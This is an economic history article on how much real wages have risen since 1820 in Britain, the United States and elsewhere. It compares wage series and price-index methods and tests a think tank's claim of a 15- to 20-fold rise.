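# Long-run growth in real wages since 1820 and the role of labour-saving innovation

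## What is a real wage, and what is credited with raising it?

A real wage measures what a worker's pay can buy. It is the nominal wage, the amount of money the worker receives, divided by a price index, so if pay and prices both double, the real wage is unchanged. In the countries that industrialised first, real wages are many times higher now than they were around 1820. The usual explanation is that each worker came to produce more, both because of labour-saving machines and because people, firms and regions specialised, making fewer kinds of things and trading for the rest.

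*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says that median wages rose "at least 15 to 20 times" and credits competition. It gives no source for the multiple. It argues that firms that installed labour-saving machinery had to lower their prices because rivals were installing it too, so owners could not keep the gain for long. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), two economists with a darker view of early industrialisation, agree that wages and living standards have risen since early industrialisation and that technology created new jobs and wealth. But they object that so long a view hides people such as the handloom weavers, whose real wages fell steeply when power looms displaced them. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an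 essay Tabarrok published in January 2025, applies the same history to AI. It relies on the observation that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, has held constant for more than 200 years.

### Adjusting pay for prices

A price index, usually set at 100 in a base year, tracks the cost of a list of goods. The choice of goods depends on the question being asked. *Three Wages and Two Prices* (Pencavel, 2025) uses two lists to measure the real wages of American workers outside farming. It starts from the nominal hourly wage, which is everything employers pay for labour, including contributions to health and pension plans, divided by hours worked. Dividing this wage by consumer prices gives the consumption wage, which is what pay buys. Dividing it by the prices of what the economy produces gives the product wage, which is what an hour of labour costs an employer in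 terms of the goods that labour makes.

For comparisons across countries and centuries, historians often use a cruder measure. The subsistence ratio in Clio Infra, a group of databases on world history since 1500, is the number of minimal daily baskets of goods that a male unskilled building labourer could buy with a day's wage. The basket in the OECD study *How Was Life?*, as quoted in the newspaper Red Flag, supplies 1,940 kilocalories and at least 40 grams of protein. A ratio of one means that a day's wage buys enough to keep one person alive for a day.

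The choice matters even when everyone agrees on what a worker earned. Suppose a labourer earns 10 coins a day in one year and his great-grandson earns 120. Over that period, the consumer price index rises from 100 to 300, the output price index from 100 to 240, and the cost of the subsistence basket from 2 coins to 4.

| Measure | First year | Later year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal wage (coins a day) | 10 | 120 | 12 |
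| Consumption wage (first-year coins) | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Product wage (first-year coins) | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Subsistence ratio (baskets a day) | 5 | 30 | 6 |

The example's numbers are invented, but the gaps between its rows also appear in real data. Pencavel points out that consumer prices include imports and sales taxes, while the output index excludes both. The output index also includes goods that households never buy, such as factory machinery. In the United States, consumer prices rose more than output prices between 1948 and 2019, so the consumption wage rose less than the product wage. The subsistence ratio rises fastest in the example because basic food became cheap relative to everything else. The great-grandson's pay could buy thirty baskets, but he spends most of it on things the basket omits, and their prices rose more.

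Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sensibly recommends the consumption wage for measuring workers' living standards and the product wage for working out how national income divides between workers and owners.

### From output to wages

That second use rests on a piece of accounting. Let W be the average nominal wage, L the number of workers, P the price of output and Y the quantity of output. Total pay is W × L and national income is P × Y, so the labour share is (W × L) / (P × Y). Rearranging gives:

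W / P = labour share × (Y / L)

The average product wage equals labour's share of income times output per worker. This is true by definition in any economy, however pay is set. If output per worker is worth 100 and labour receives 60% of income, the average product wage is 60.

Under the equation, redistribution alone can raise wages only so far, because the labour share cannot exceed 100%. Crafts takes 55.8% as Britain's labour share in 1800. Had workers received all national income from then on, with output per worker unchanged, the average product wage would have risen about 1.8-fold and then stopped. A 15-fold rise from that starting point requires output per worker to grow more than eightfold, even if owners end up with nothing. Lasting wage growth on the scale of the claim therefore needs growth in labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour worked. The OECD, whose members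 are mostly rich countries, ties employers' ability to raise pay to productivity, which it measures as real value added per hour.

Productivity growth does not guarantee wage growth, because the labour share can fall. The average wage can also rise while most people's pay does not, and ITIF's multiple is for the median wage, the wage of the worker in the middle, which the equation does not cover. Workers' living standards depend on the consumption wage, which equals the product wage multiplied by the ratio of output prices to consumer prices. That ratio moves with foreign trade. Australia's Productivity Commission lists the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, among the reasons real wages diverge from productivity. In early nineteenth-century Britain, export prices were falling fast, above all for cotton cloth, and Crafts finds that product wages grew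 faster than consumption wages as a result. Trade can therefore affect living standards both by letting a country specialise and produce more per worker and by changing what its output will buy.

Output per worker may itself rise because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same inputs yield more. Growth accounting separates the two. Take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labour, capital and land, each weighted by the share of national income it earns; the remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Per worker, this becomes:

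growth of output per worker = capital's share × growth of capital per worker + land's share × growth of land per worker + TFP growth

If capital earns 30% of income and capital per worker grows by 2% a year, capital deepening adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. If output per worker grows by 1.5% a year and land per worker is constant, TFP growth accounts for the other 0.9 points.

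Crafts also computes TFP from the income side. All output is somebody's income, so TFP growth must equal the growth of wages, profit rates and land rents, each weighted by its share of income and measured in output prices. TFP growth therefore always raises the reward of at least one input, but that input need not be labour, so the formula alone cannot show that workers gained. TFP is also a poor proxy for machinery, because it includes the effects of better organisation, finer specialisation and data errors, while part of a new machine's effect may be counted as capital deepening instead.

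### Annual rates and multiples

A 15-fold rise over 200 years requires growth of about 1.36% a year, and a 20-fold rise requires about 1.51%. These rates would be hard to tell apart over a decade, but after two centuries the resulting wages differ by five times the original wage.

Small errors in the price index compound in the same way. If the index overstates inflation by a quarter of a percentage point a year, a measured 15-fold rise is really more than 24-fold. If it understates inflation by as much, the true multiple is about nine. Historians have revised growth estimates by much more than that. Crafts reports that an older estimate put the growth of British labour productivity at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, roughly one percentage point above what later work supports. An error of one point a year over thirty years changes the final level by about a third, and that error carries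 through to every later multiple.

Maddison (2007), in *Fluctuations in the momentum of growth within the capitalist epoch*, finds that British GDP rose 33-fold and American GDP 635-fold between 1820 and 2001, which works out at about 1.95% and 3.63% a year. Those totals include the output of a growing population, and America's grew enormously, so they don't show how much more an American worker earned.

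### What "labour-saving" means

In everyday use, a labour-saving invention is one that produces the same output with less work. If a bushel of wheat took ten hours to grow and now takes five, the change saved labour, whether it came from a reaping machine, better seed or a drained field. Labour per unit of output (L/Y) is the inverse of labour productivity (Y/L), so by this definition nearly all productivity growth is labour-saving. Crediting labour-saving innovation with the rise in wages then means little more than that wages rose because output per worker rose. The wage equation already implies that a large rise could hardly have happened any other way.

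Labour-saving innovation can also mean, more narrowly, automation, in which a machine takes over a task that people did. This includes the power loom but not better seed. Under this meaning, the claim that labour-saving innovation raises wages could be false, because the loom removes the need for a weaver at that task. Any gain to wages has to come from cheaper cloth or from demand for labour elsewhere. Economists study these effects with task models, in which people or capital perform each of the many tasks that make up production.

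The British economist John Hicks defined the term more strictly in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932, using marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs are held fixed. An invention is labour-saving if its initial effect is to raise the marginal product of capital relative to that of labour, capital-saving if it does the reverse, and neutral if the ratio does not change. Suppose an extra worker adds 10 units of output and an extra machine adds 5. An invention that raises these to 12 and 8 is labour-saving by Hicks's definition, even though it also raises labour's marginal product. One that changes them to 9 and 8 is also labour-saving, but it lowers labour's marginal product. If each input is paid its marginal product, as under competition, wages rise after the first invention and fall after the second. Labour's share of income falls in both cases, before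 any adjustment in the quantities of labour and capital.

Hicks chose this definition over one he drew from the work of Arthur Pigou, which would have called an invention labour-saving only if it lowered labour's marginal product absolutely. Hicks objected that most inventions probably raise the marginal products of both labour and capital, so that definition would class them all as neutral, including the many that favour capital. His standard example of a capital-saving invention was wireless, which carries a message without a cable. Wireless presumably also cut the labour needed per message, since nobody had to make or lay the cable, so the same invention can save labour in the everyday sense and capital in Hicks's sense.

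He thought that most inventions people call labour-saving were also labour-saving in his sense. His explanation was that when capital accumulates faster than the workforce grows, labour becomes relatively expensive, and inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages may therefore lead to mechanisation, so a historical record in which the two rise together is consistent with either causing the other, or both. Allen (2021) argues that more expensive labour pushed British producers towards labour-saving methods during the Industrial Revolution, and later pushed American producers towards mass production.

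Hicks thought it possible but very unlikely that invention would cause a general fall in real wages. He expected any such fall to be temporary, because higher profits would pay for new capital that would raise wages again. He was less hopeful about labour's share, which he expected to decline in the periods when wages grew fastest. The wage equation allows wages to rise while labour's share falls. If output per worker doubles while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, the average product wage still rises by 80%.

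### Why the count starts in 1820

The use of 1820 as a starting point owes much to Angus Maddison, an economic historian whose national income estimates underlie much long-run comparison. For most countries outside his annual series, Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) gives figures for a few benchmark years, and the modern ones begin with 1820. For earlier centuries, the fullest evidence is on population, and income per head grew much more slowly. Average world income per head rose by about 50% between 1000 and 1820, or about 0.05% a year, according to the OECD Development Centre's web page on his work, also titled *The World Economy*. Clio Infra's series on labourers' real wages also begins in 1820.

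Starting in 1820 also avoids the Napoleonic Wars, when wholesale prices peaked. But the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff, whose dates Maddison reproduces, dated the long decline that followed from 1810–17 to 1844–51, so prices were still falling in 1820 and for decades afterwards. In those years a labourer whose money wage never changed could have grown steadily better off, so an estimate of the early gains depends heavily on how well the price index captures the fall.

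The machines arrived before 1820. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame for spinning cotton in 1769, and James Watt patented his steam engine the same year. But starting in 1820 instead of 1770 makes little difference to the multiple by which British wages have grown. In the series that Crafts uses, the consumption wage was only 11.6% higher in 1820 than in 1770.

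## How much have real wages risen since 1820?

In Britain, average real earnings were about 11 times as high in 2010 as in the 1820s. Clark (2011), in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, puts them at £2,125 a year in the 1820s and £23,504 in 2010, both in 2010 prices. American wages grew faster. According to the yearly figures in Officer's *Compensation of Manufacturing Workers* (2022), an hour's pay for production workers (factory staff paid by the hour) bought 31 times as much in 2006 as in 1820. A second British series, the University of Sussex's *Annual growth rates of real earnings, 1873-2001*, gives growth by period, using the economic historian Charles Feinstein's data before 1963 and official earnings data from then on.

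All of these are consumption wages.

| Series | Whose pay | Price index | Years | Multiple | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | All British earners, per year (England only before 1870) | Clark's own to 1869, then Feinstein's, official retail prices from 1947 | 1820s–2010 | 11.1 | 1.30% |
| Feinstein, extended by the University of Sussex | British average earnings | Consumer prices, from Feinstein in the earlier years | 1873–2001 | 7.3 | 1.56% |
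| Officer, with benefits | American production workers in manufacturing, per hour | US consumer prices | 1820–2006 | 31.0 | 1.86% |
| Officer, cash earnings only | The same workers | US consumer prices | 1820–2006 | 23.3 | 1.71% |

The British and American rows are not strictly comparable. Clark's British series measures yearly pay for all workers, including the well paid, while Officer's American series measures hourly pay for manual workers in manufacturing. Hourly pay rises faster than yearly pay when working hours fall.

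### Britain

Clark starts from the Victorian economist Leone Levi's estimate of what English men, women and children earned in 1866. He projects it backwards using the day wages of farm workers, coal miners and builders, weighting each by the share of men in that kind of work and using builders' wages for everyone outside farming and mining. He assumes a working year of 300 days throughout, which he admits is contentious. For 1870 to 1962 he uses builders' wages and adds 0.18% a year to account for the growing numbers of teachers, accountants and other salaried workers, which he calls "a rough and ready procedure". From 1963 he uses official average earnings.

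Part of the early rise came from men moving out of farm labour, which paid the least. Between the 1820s and the 1860s, Clark's average male day wage rose by 30.1% in money terms. Farm wages rose by 16%, builders' by 25% to 28% and miners' by just under 30%, so the average grew faster than any of the wages that went into it. Over the same years, the share of men in farming and fishing fell from 35% to 24%.

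Clark's series is weakest around 1870. Real earnings rise by 30% between the 1860s and the 1870s, the largest increase from one decade to the next since the Black Death, and his method changes at the same point in the series. Feinstein's series rises 7.3-fold between 1873 and 2001, whereas Clark's rises only sixfold between the 1870s and the 2000s. If Clark's figure for the 1870s were about a fifth too high, the two would roughly agree from then on, and his estimate of total growth since the 1820s would still hold. Using Clark's series up to the 1870s and Feinstein's afterwards instead gives a 13-fold rise by 2001, but this probably counts some growth twice.

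Thomas and Dimsdale's *A Millennium of Macroeconomic Data for the UK*, the Bank of England's collection of long-run statistics, includes another widely used wage series. According to the documentation for Our World in Data's *Real Average Weekly Wages* (2017), the pay figures come from several works by Feinstein, one by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, and official data. The price figures come from a similar set of sources that also includes work by Robert Allen.

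The Bank's series and Clark's show similar money earnings at both the start and the end of the period. FRED's *Average Weekly Earnings Per Person in the United Kingdom*, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's copy of the Bank's figures, averages just under 58p a week for 1806 to 1810, or about £30 over 52 weeks. Clark has £27.55 a year for the 1800s and £33.89 for the 1810s. Clark's 2010 figure works out at £452 a week, and FRED has £468.50 for 2012. Any large gap between the two series in how much real earnings have grown since the early nineteenth century must therefore come mainly from prices.

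Real wages have grown little since Clark's series ends. Average weekly earnings were £491.50 in 2015, on the Bank's figures, and £753 by April 2026, according to the official figures in Royal London's *Average weekly earnings*. Consumer prices had risen by 42.1% since 2015, according to the index in economy.com's *United Kingdom*, so real pay had grown by about 8% over more than ten years. Soft Machines' *The end of wage growth in the UK*, a blog post that plots the Bank's data alongside official figures up to 2025, describes the previous 15 years as flat. Adding the whole 8% to Clark's total would bring the British multiple to about 12, a generous estimate because pay lagged behind prices in the first years after 2010.

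### Moving the starting year

Clark's decade averages make it easy to see how much depends on where the count begins.

| Start | Real earnings at the start (2010 pounds) | Multiple to 2010 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 1,753 | 13.4 | 1.27% |
| 1820s | 2,125 | 11.1 | 1.30% |
| 1850s | 2,819 | 8.3 | 1.37% |

The annual rate hardly changes from the top row to the bottom, but the multiple falls by more than a third, so a multiple is much less informative without its starting date.

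Measuring from an earlier date does not always give a larger multiple. On Clark's figures, English real earnings in the 1440s, after plague had made labour scarce, were £2,789, well above their 1820s level and not exceeded until the 1850s. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of a 300-day working year, which Humphries and Weisdorf avoid in *Unreal Wages?* by using the pay of workers hired by the year. But because real wages rose and fell in long swings, Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, finds no trend in builders' real wages before 1800.

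Historians also disagree about how low wages were in 1820. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, identifies a slump in real pay from 1798 to 1822. If so, growth measured from 1820 includes the recovery from that slump. Clark's averages show barely any slump, with real earnings falling by 1.5% between the 1790s and the 1800s and then rising by 8% in the next decade.

Much of the disagreement comes from farm pay. Clark's money wages differ most from Feinstein's between 1795 and 1815, and Feinstein took his farm wages for those years from a series that Arthur Bowley published in 1898. That series had no reliable benchmark between 1795 and 1824, which worried Feinstein. Clark replaced it with his own series.

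### The United States

Officer's real hourly wage, in 1982–84 dollars, rose from $0.39 in 1820 to $12.09 in 2006. He reports a 37-fold rise since 1800.

The choice of 1820 as the starting year matters even more here than in Britain, because Officer's series gives figures for single years. Money pay in manufacturing fell to 4.4 cents an hour in 1820, its lowest since 1803, and recovered to 5 cents the next year. Measured from 1821, the rise is 26-fold instead of 31-fold. It is 19-fold from 1830 and 15-fold from 1850.

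Falling prices account for most of this early growth. Between 1815 and 1830, money pay rose only from 5.1 to 5.7 cents an hour, but real pay nearly doubled. Donald Adams's study of Philadelphia, which Officer did not use to build his series, implies similar real wage growth over the same period, at 4.05% a year compared with Officer's 4.15%.

Estimates of real wage growth between 1821 and 1860 conflict. Using pay records of civilians who worked for the US Army, Robert Margo found growth of 0.84% a year, which raises real pay by 39% over the period. Officer's series grows by 1.80% a year, which doubles it. Officer allows that either series could be wrong, but also suggests that both could be right, because Margo's covers only men, while women's pay in manufacturing was growing very rapidly. The choice of series has a large effect on the total rise. With Margo's growth rate up to 1860 and Officer's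 figures afterwards, real wages rose about 18-fold from 1821 to 2006.

Benefits account for part of the rise in compensation. Officer treats them as zero before 1900, but by 2006 employers' spending on pensions, health insurance and other benefits made up a quarter of compensation. Cash earnings alone rose 23-fold from 1820.

Officer also proposes measuring how many hours a production worker must work to pay for everything that an average American consumer unit, roughly a household, buys in a year. This fell from 5,338 hours in 1900 to 1,986 in 2006. By this measure workers' purchasing power rose 2.7-fold, while the real wage rose 7.2-fold, and Officer concludes that the real wage exaggerates the improvement. That conclusion seems too strong, because the average household bought far more in 2006 than in 1900. His measure is a good guide to how production workers fared relative to other consumers,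 but it understates how much more their pay could buy.

There is no comparable multiple for unskilled Americans. Williamson's *An Index of the Wage of Unskilled Labor* combines Margo's work, an earlier index by Paul David and Peter Solar, and government surveys into a series starting in 1774. MeasuringWorth, a website of long-run economic statistics, explained that extending the series past 1973 meant merging two official series and using a third to link them. The website's *Annual Wages in the United States* now ends the unskilled index in 1940. MeasuringWorth explains that so many unskilled workers acquired skills during the Second World War that any index of unskilled pay today would describe a small and different group. The index is also not adjusted for changes in prices.

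The same page extends the production workers' money wage to 2025 by linking it to an official series for manufacturing compensation, but Officer's published real wage stops in 2006. Another 19 years of growth at the real wage's average pace since 1973 would raise the multiple only from 31 to 32 or 33.

### Testing "at least 15 to 20 times"

The think tank ITIF's figure is too high for Britain. Clark's series shows real wages rising by a factor of 11 from the 1820s and 13 from the 1800s. With 2010 as the end point, the factor reaches 15 only from a start in the 1720s or earlier, and 20 only from the 1320s or earlier. The joined series, at 13 in 2001, might stand at 14 or 15 today, so the most favourable reading of the British evidence could just about support ITIF's lower figure of 15, but not its "at least".

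The claim holds up better for American factory workers. Officer's estimates put the rise in their real wages since 1820 at more than 20-fold, with or without benefits. Using Margo's slower growth before 1860 still gives a multiple within ITIF's range. However, an American estimate that starts in 1850 only just reaches 15-fold.

ITIF also wrote of median wages, which neither Clark nor Officer measures. If the British average rose 11-fold, a 15-fold rise in the median would require pay to have become considerably more equal, with the median growing about 36% relative to the average. That is possible, since some workers were paid far below the average in 1866, when a farm labourer earned less than 26 pence a day and the average Englishman earned 45, but it would need evidence. A better defence of the 15-fold figure might be that price indices miss new and improved goods. Officer thinks this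 bias makes his own series understate the gain in living standards.

### When the growth came

Growth was very uneven in both countries. The British column below uses Clark up to the 1870s and the Feinstein-based rates afterwards, so its dates differ slightly from the American ones.

| Period | Britain: growth a year | Britain: multiple | United States: growth a year | United States: multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
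| 1820–1870 (Britain 1820s–1870s) | 1.2% | 1.8 | 1.7% | 2.3 |
| 1870–1913 (Britain 1873–1913) | 1.0% | 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| 1913–1950 (Britain 1913–1951) | 1.5% | 1.7 | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 1950–1973 (Britain 1951–1973) | 2.7% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| 1973 onwards (Britain to 2001, US to 2006) | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.1 |

The British figure for the first period includes the doubtful jump around 1870. Up to the 1860s, real earnings in Clark's series grew by only about 0.9% a year. Historians dispute how long before the middle of the century even that growth began.

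In both Britain and the United States, only about a seventh of the total rise in real wages came before 1913. Nearly half of the British rise and more than three-quarters of the American one came between 1913 and 1973. The later gains were larger partly because a given percentage adds more to a high wage than to a low one. Comparing growth over equal periods is a fairer test of whether it sped up. American real pay grew at almost the same pace before and after 1913, rising 5.3-fold in the 93 years before and 5.9-fold in the 93 years after. British growth did speed up, with real earnings rising 2.7-fold between the 1820s and 1913 and 4.9-fold over a similar period from 1913 to 2001.

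American real hourly pay grew fastest during the Great Depression, rather than in the post-war boom. It rose by half, from $3.16 in 1930 to $4.78 in 1940, because prices fell while money wages rose by more than a quarter over the decade. Hourly wages exclude the unemployed, so this gain went to those who kept their jobs. Clark notes that British real wages also rose in the 1930s.

After 1973, real wages grew much more slowly in the United States than in Britain. American production workers' real compensation grew by less than 9% in 33 years. All of that growth came as benefits, and their real cash earnings fell by about 4%. British real earnings rose by more than half between 1973 and 2001, then slowed sharply. Some of the difference must come from coverage, because only the British figures include managers and professionals.

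The timing of Britain's post-war wage growth is also less certain than the table suggests. Replacing Feinstein's earnings series with the official index from 1963, as the Sussex table does, lowers growth between 1963 and 1976 and raises it afterwards.

### Wages and output per person

GDP per person is the usual rough measure of how rich a country has become. The multiples below come from figures de Jong took from the Maddison Project, a database that continues Angus Maddison's work.

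| | 1800–1913 | 1913–2010 | 1800–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| United States | 4.1 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Germany | 3.7 | 5.7 | 21.0 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 |
| Argentina | 4.1 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| South Africa | 1.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| China (from 1820) | 0.9 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| India | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| World (from 1820) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 11.0 |

In both Britain and the United States, wages appear to have grown more than GDP per person. Clark's estimates of real earnings rose 13.4-fold from the 1800s to 2010, while British GDP per person rose 11.3-fold. Officer's estimates of hourly compensation rose 37-fold from 1800 to 2006, while American GDP per person rose 23.5-fold to 2010. This is possible because GDP per person divides output among everyone, including children and the retired, and does not account for hours worked. When hours fall, pay per hour can grow faster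 than output per person even if workers' share of income stays the same.

American real wages have grown more than GDP per person, but nearly all of the difference arose before 1913, when the wage data are poorest. Between 1800 and 1913, Officer's real wage rose 6.2-fold while GDP per person rose 4.1-fold. Since 1913, hourly pay and GDP per person have both risen a little less than sixfold. Replacing Officer's growth rate with Margo's for 1821 to 1860 cuts the pre-1913 wage multiple to 4.2, which almost closes the gap. This is a reason to take the lower American estimates seriously, but it doesn't prove them right, because hours and the share of people in work also changed over the century.

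### The rest of the world

Few countries have wage series as long as these, so world comparisons rely on the subsistence ratios in the Clio Infra database, which run from 1820 to 2008. These ratios count how many subsistence baskets a wage buys. They show the level of pay as well as its growth, and can be used to compare, for example, a builder in Istanbul with one in London.

The compilers drew on three kinds of source. For much of the nineteenth century, they used historians' studies of particular places. Many of the European figures came from Allen's work, and those for Istanbul came from more than 6,000 account books kept by charitable soup kitchens and the Topkapı Palace. For British colonies from roughly 1840 to 1912, they used the Blue Books, the statistics that colonial administrators sent to London each year. From 1924, they used the October Inquiry, in which the International Labour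 Organisation (ILO) asks national statistical offices about wages, hours and retail prices. They then used the prices to convert pay into baskets of goods, and filled some of the remaining gaps using changes in older real wage indices.

Joining these sources makes the estimates less reliable. Blue Book prices were sometimes for farm produce rather than goods in shops, and the wages were not always typical. Statistical offices sent the ILO whatever figures they already had. Some sent average hourly pay from employer surveys, while others sent legal minimum or maximum rates, or the lowest rates allowed by collective agreements. Coverage grew from 15 countries in 1924 to more than 50 in the 1950s and more than 130 after 1983, so the early world figures describe a much smaller part of the world. The interactive charts that accompany the OECD study *How Was Life?* repeat a country's previous value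 wherever data are missing, so a flat line may reflect missing data rather than stagnant pay.

De Zwart, van Leeuwen and van Leeuwen-Li used these ratios in *Real Wages since 1820* (2014). They found that in the first half of the nineteenth century, unskilled labourers in large parts of the world earned barely more than subsistence. The exceptions were parts of Western Europe and, above all, the "Western Offshoots", Maddison's term for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Differences between countries then widened rapidly before narrowing in the late twentieth century.

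Regional gaps in real wages had opened before 1820. De Zwart (2025) reviews two decades of research in *The long-run evolution of global real wages* and reports that, from about 1720, unskilled men in England and the Low Countries earned more than those elsewhere in Europe and in Asia. Wages in Britain's northern American colonies were higher still, and Latin America's were in the middle. The large proportional rise in American wages since 1820 therefore started from a level already high by world standards.

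Outside the leading countries, wages followed very different paths. In *Wage Systems and Inequalities in Global History*, Carvalhal, Lucassen and colleagues describe Chinese real wages as falling through the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth, and not rising until after the 1850s. Japanese rural labourers were extremely poor up to 1870. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, labourers in West Africa earned significantly more in real terms than those in Tokyo or Beijing, and their wages rose over the colonial period. Argentina's wages were remarkably high for much of the nineteenth century because it had so much land per worker.

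China's long decline is also a reason not to treat the low wages of 1820 as normal for earlier centuries. *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, which compares subsistence wages, height and mortality in five regions, similarly argues that 90% of humanity is unlikely to have lived in extreme poverty before the nineteenth century, contrary to what accounts based on GDP often imply. If some regions had been better off earlier, part of their later growth was recovery.

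All these comparisons use the day wages of unskilled men. De Zwart considers it a major task for future research to build a new dataset that accounts for days worked, rural pay and the earnings of other family members.

GDP per person diverged in a similar way. The OECD's *How Was Life?* finds that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950, and attributes the widening to rapid industrialisation. According to CIRSD's summary of the study, also titled *How Was Life?*, the distribution of income among the world's people had a single peak in the nineteenth century. It increasingly split into two peaks, one poor and one rich, between 1910 and 1970, and these merged again between 1980 and 2000.

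China accounts for much of the later convergence. By de Jong's figures, American GDP per person was about twice China's in the early nineteenth century, nearly ten times in 1913 and less than four times in 2010. India had also begun to grow quickly by 2010, but American GDP per person was still nine times India's, compared with eight times in 1913.

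## How does the choice of prices change the answer?

British real earnings have risen 11-fold since the 1820s, as measured with existing price indexes. If those indexes overstated inflation, an error of less than 0.2 percentage points a year would be enough to make the true rise 15-fold. Published estimates of the error in modern American indexes are several times as large. Much of the error arises because the goods themselves change, a problem no statistician can avoid over two centuries.

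The Boskin Commission (1996), which the US Senate Finance Committee appointed to study the consumer price index (CPI), traced the problem to the index's fixed basket of goods. A fixed basket is simple to price, but it becomes less like what people actually buy as they respond to new prices and products. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travelling from Lisbon to Luanda, which took months by sailing ship, then days by steamer, and now takes hours by air. A historian can track the ship fare for a while, but flying is a different service. If travellers gladly pay twice as much to fly, it would be wrong to record that the journey has doubled in price.

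Economists would ideally measure the cost of living, meaning the least a person must spend at each date to be equally well off. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, show how far the cost of living can differ from an official index by imagining someone with $1,000 to spend from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears catalogue. Official indexes put prices in 1993 at more than ten times their 1893 level. Bresnahan and Gordon suspect most people would say that living as well in 1993 takes only three, five or seven times as much money, because the 1893 catalogue, despite its cheap work trousers, had no video recorders.

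### Two baskets, two real wages

Even when the goods stay the same, the answer depends on whose basket the historian prices. Suppose a worker earns 20 coins a week and buys 16 loaves at 1 coin each and one yard of cloth at 4 coins. Generations later, machines have made cloth cheaper. A worker now earns 200 coins a week and buys 20 loaves at 4 coins each and 60 yards of cloth at 2 coins a yard.

| Basket | Cost at first-year prices | Cost at later prices | Price index (first year = 1) | Real wage multiple |
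|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker's: 16 loaves, 1 yard | 20 | 66 | 3.30 | 3.0 |
| Later worker's: 20 loaves, 60 yards | 260 | 200 | 0.77 | 13.0 |

Both multiples are correct. The later worker can buy the first worker's basket three times over, and the first worker would have needed 13 times his pay to buy the later worker's basket. Bresnahan and Gordon explain that first-year weights exaggerate the rise in the cost of living because people shift their spending towards whatever has become relatively cheap. Last-year weights understate the rise. The geometric mean of the two multiples, a common compromise, gives a 6.3-fold rise in real wages. The Boskin Commission recommended formulas of this general kind, which use spending patterns from both periods.

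Averaging doesn't help with goods that nobody could buy in the first year, since they have no first-year price. For these goods, the economist Jerry Hausman estimates a "virtual price", the price at which nobody would have bought the product. Bresnahan and Gordon describe his test on a new breakfast cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, whose virtual price he estimated at about twice its shop price. If other new cereals were similar, the CPI for cereal could be as much as 25% too high. Bresnahan and Gordon also mention the sceptical view that people only eat a new cereal in place of an old one.

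Official price indexes usually add new products late. Cars did not enter the American CPI until 1935. According to Winship's *Introducing the "More Accurate Consumer Price Index"* (2024), mobile phones entered in 1998, by which time the successor to a handset that would have cost about $4,000 in 1984 cost under $1,000. The index therefore missed the years when prices fell most.

### The price of light

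In a 1996 study of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem of new goods by pricing the light itself instead of the candles, lamps and bulbs that produced it.

He began by measuring how much light each technology gave. He burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. Light output is measured in lumens, and a candle gives about 13. He used the output and the cost of fuel to calculate a price for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what one candle produces in 77 hours. He then divided that price by the hourly wage to find how many hours of work would buy that much light.

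| Source of light | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours | What about 60 hours of work bought |
|---|---|---|
| Wood fire, prehistory | 58 | As much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes |
| Candles, 1800 | 5.4 | One candle for 2 hours 20 minutes every evening for a year |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 0.22 | 10 days of continuous light from a bulb |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 0.00012 | 52 years of continuous light from a bulb |

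The middle column comes from HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* and the last from the BBC's account, and the two agree closely. Between 1800 and 1992, the working time needed to buy a given amount of light fell about 45,000-fold. Bresnahan and Gordon's summary puts the fall in its money price at about 300-fold, so the rest reflects a roughly 150-fold rise in money wages.

A conventional index misses most of this. It can track the price of candles, and later of kerosene or electricity, but it leaves out the gain when a household switches from one to the next. DeLong (1998) notes in *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* that these switches brought the largest gains, especially in the fifty years around 1900. The economist Paul Ormerod puts the resulting gap between the conventional price of light and Nordhaus's at a factor of 900 to 1,600.

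British evidence shows a similar fall in the price of light. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, find that lighting in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. Nordhaus's American figures imply a fall of about 3,500-fold after adjusting for general inflation. The decline has continued. In 2000 prices, a million lumen-hours in Britain cost £2.15 in 2023, compared with about £34,000 in the 1300s, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*.

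Nordhaus then asked what would happen to real wages if other prices contained similar errors. He sorted goods and services into three groups, from those that had changed little, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care, and assumed a rate of bias for each group. American real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992 on conventional figures, 40-fold under his low-bias assumptions and 190-fold under his high-bias ones. These results imply that conventional indexes overstated inflation by about 0.6 percentage points a year in the low-bias case and 1.4 in the high-bias case.

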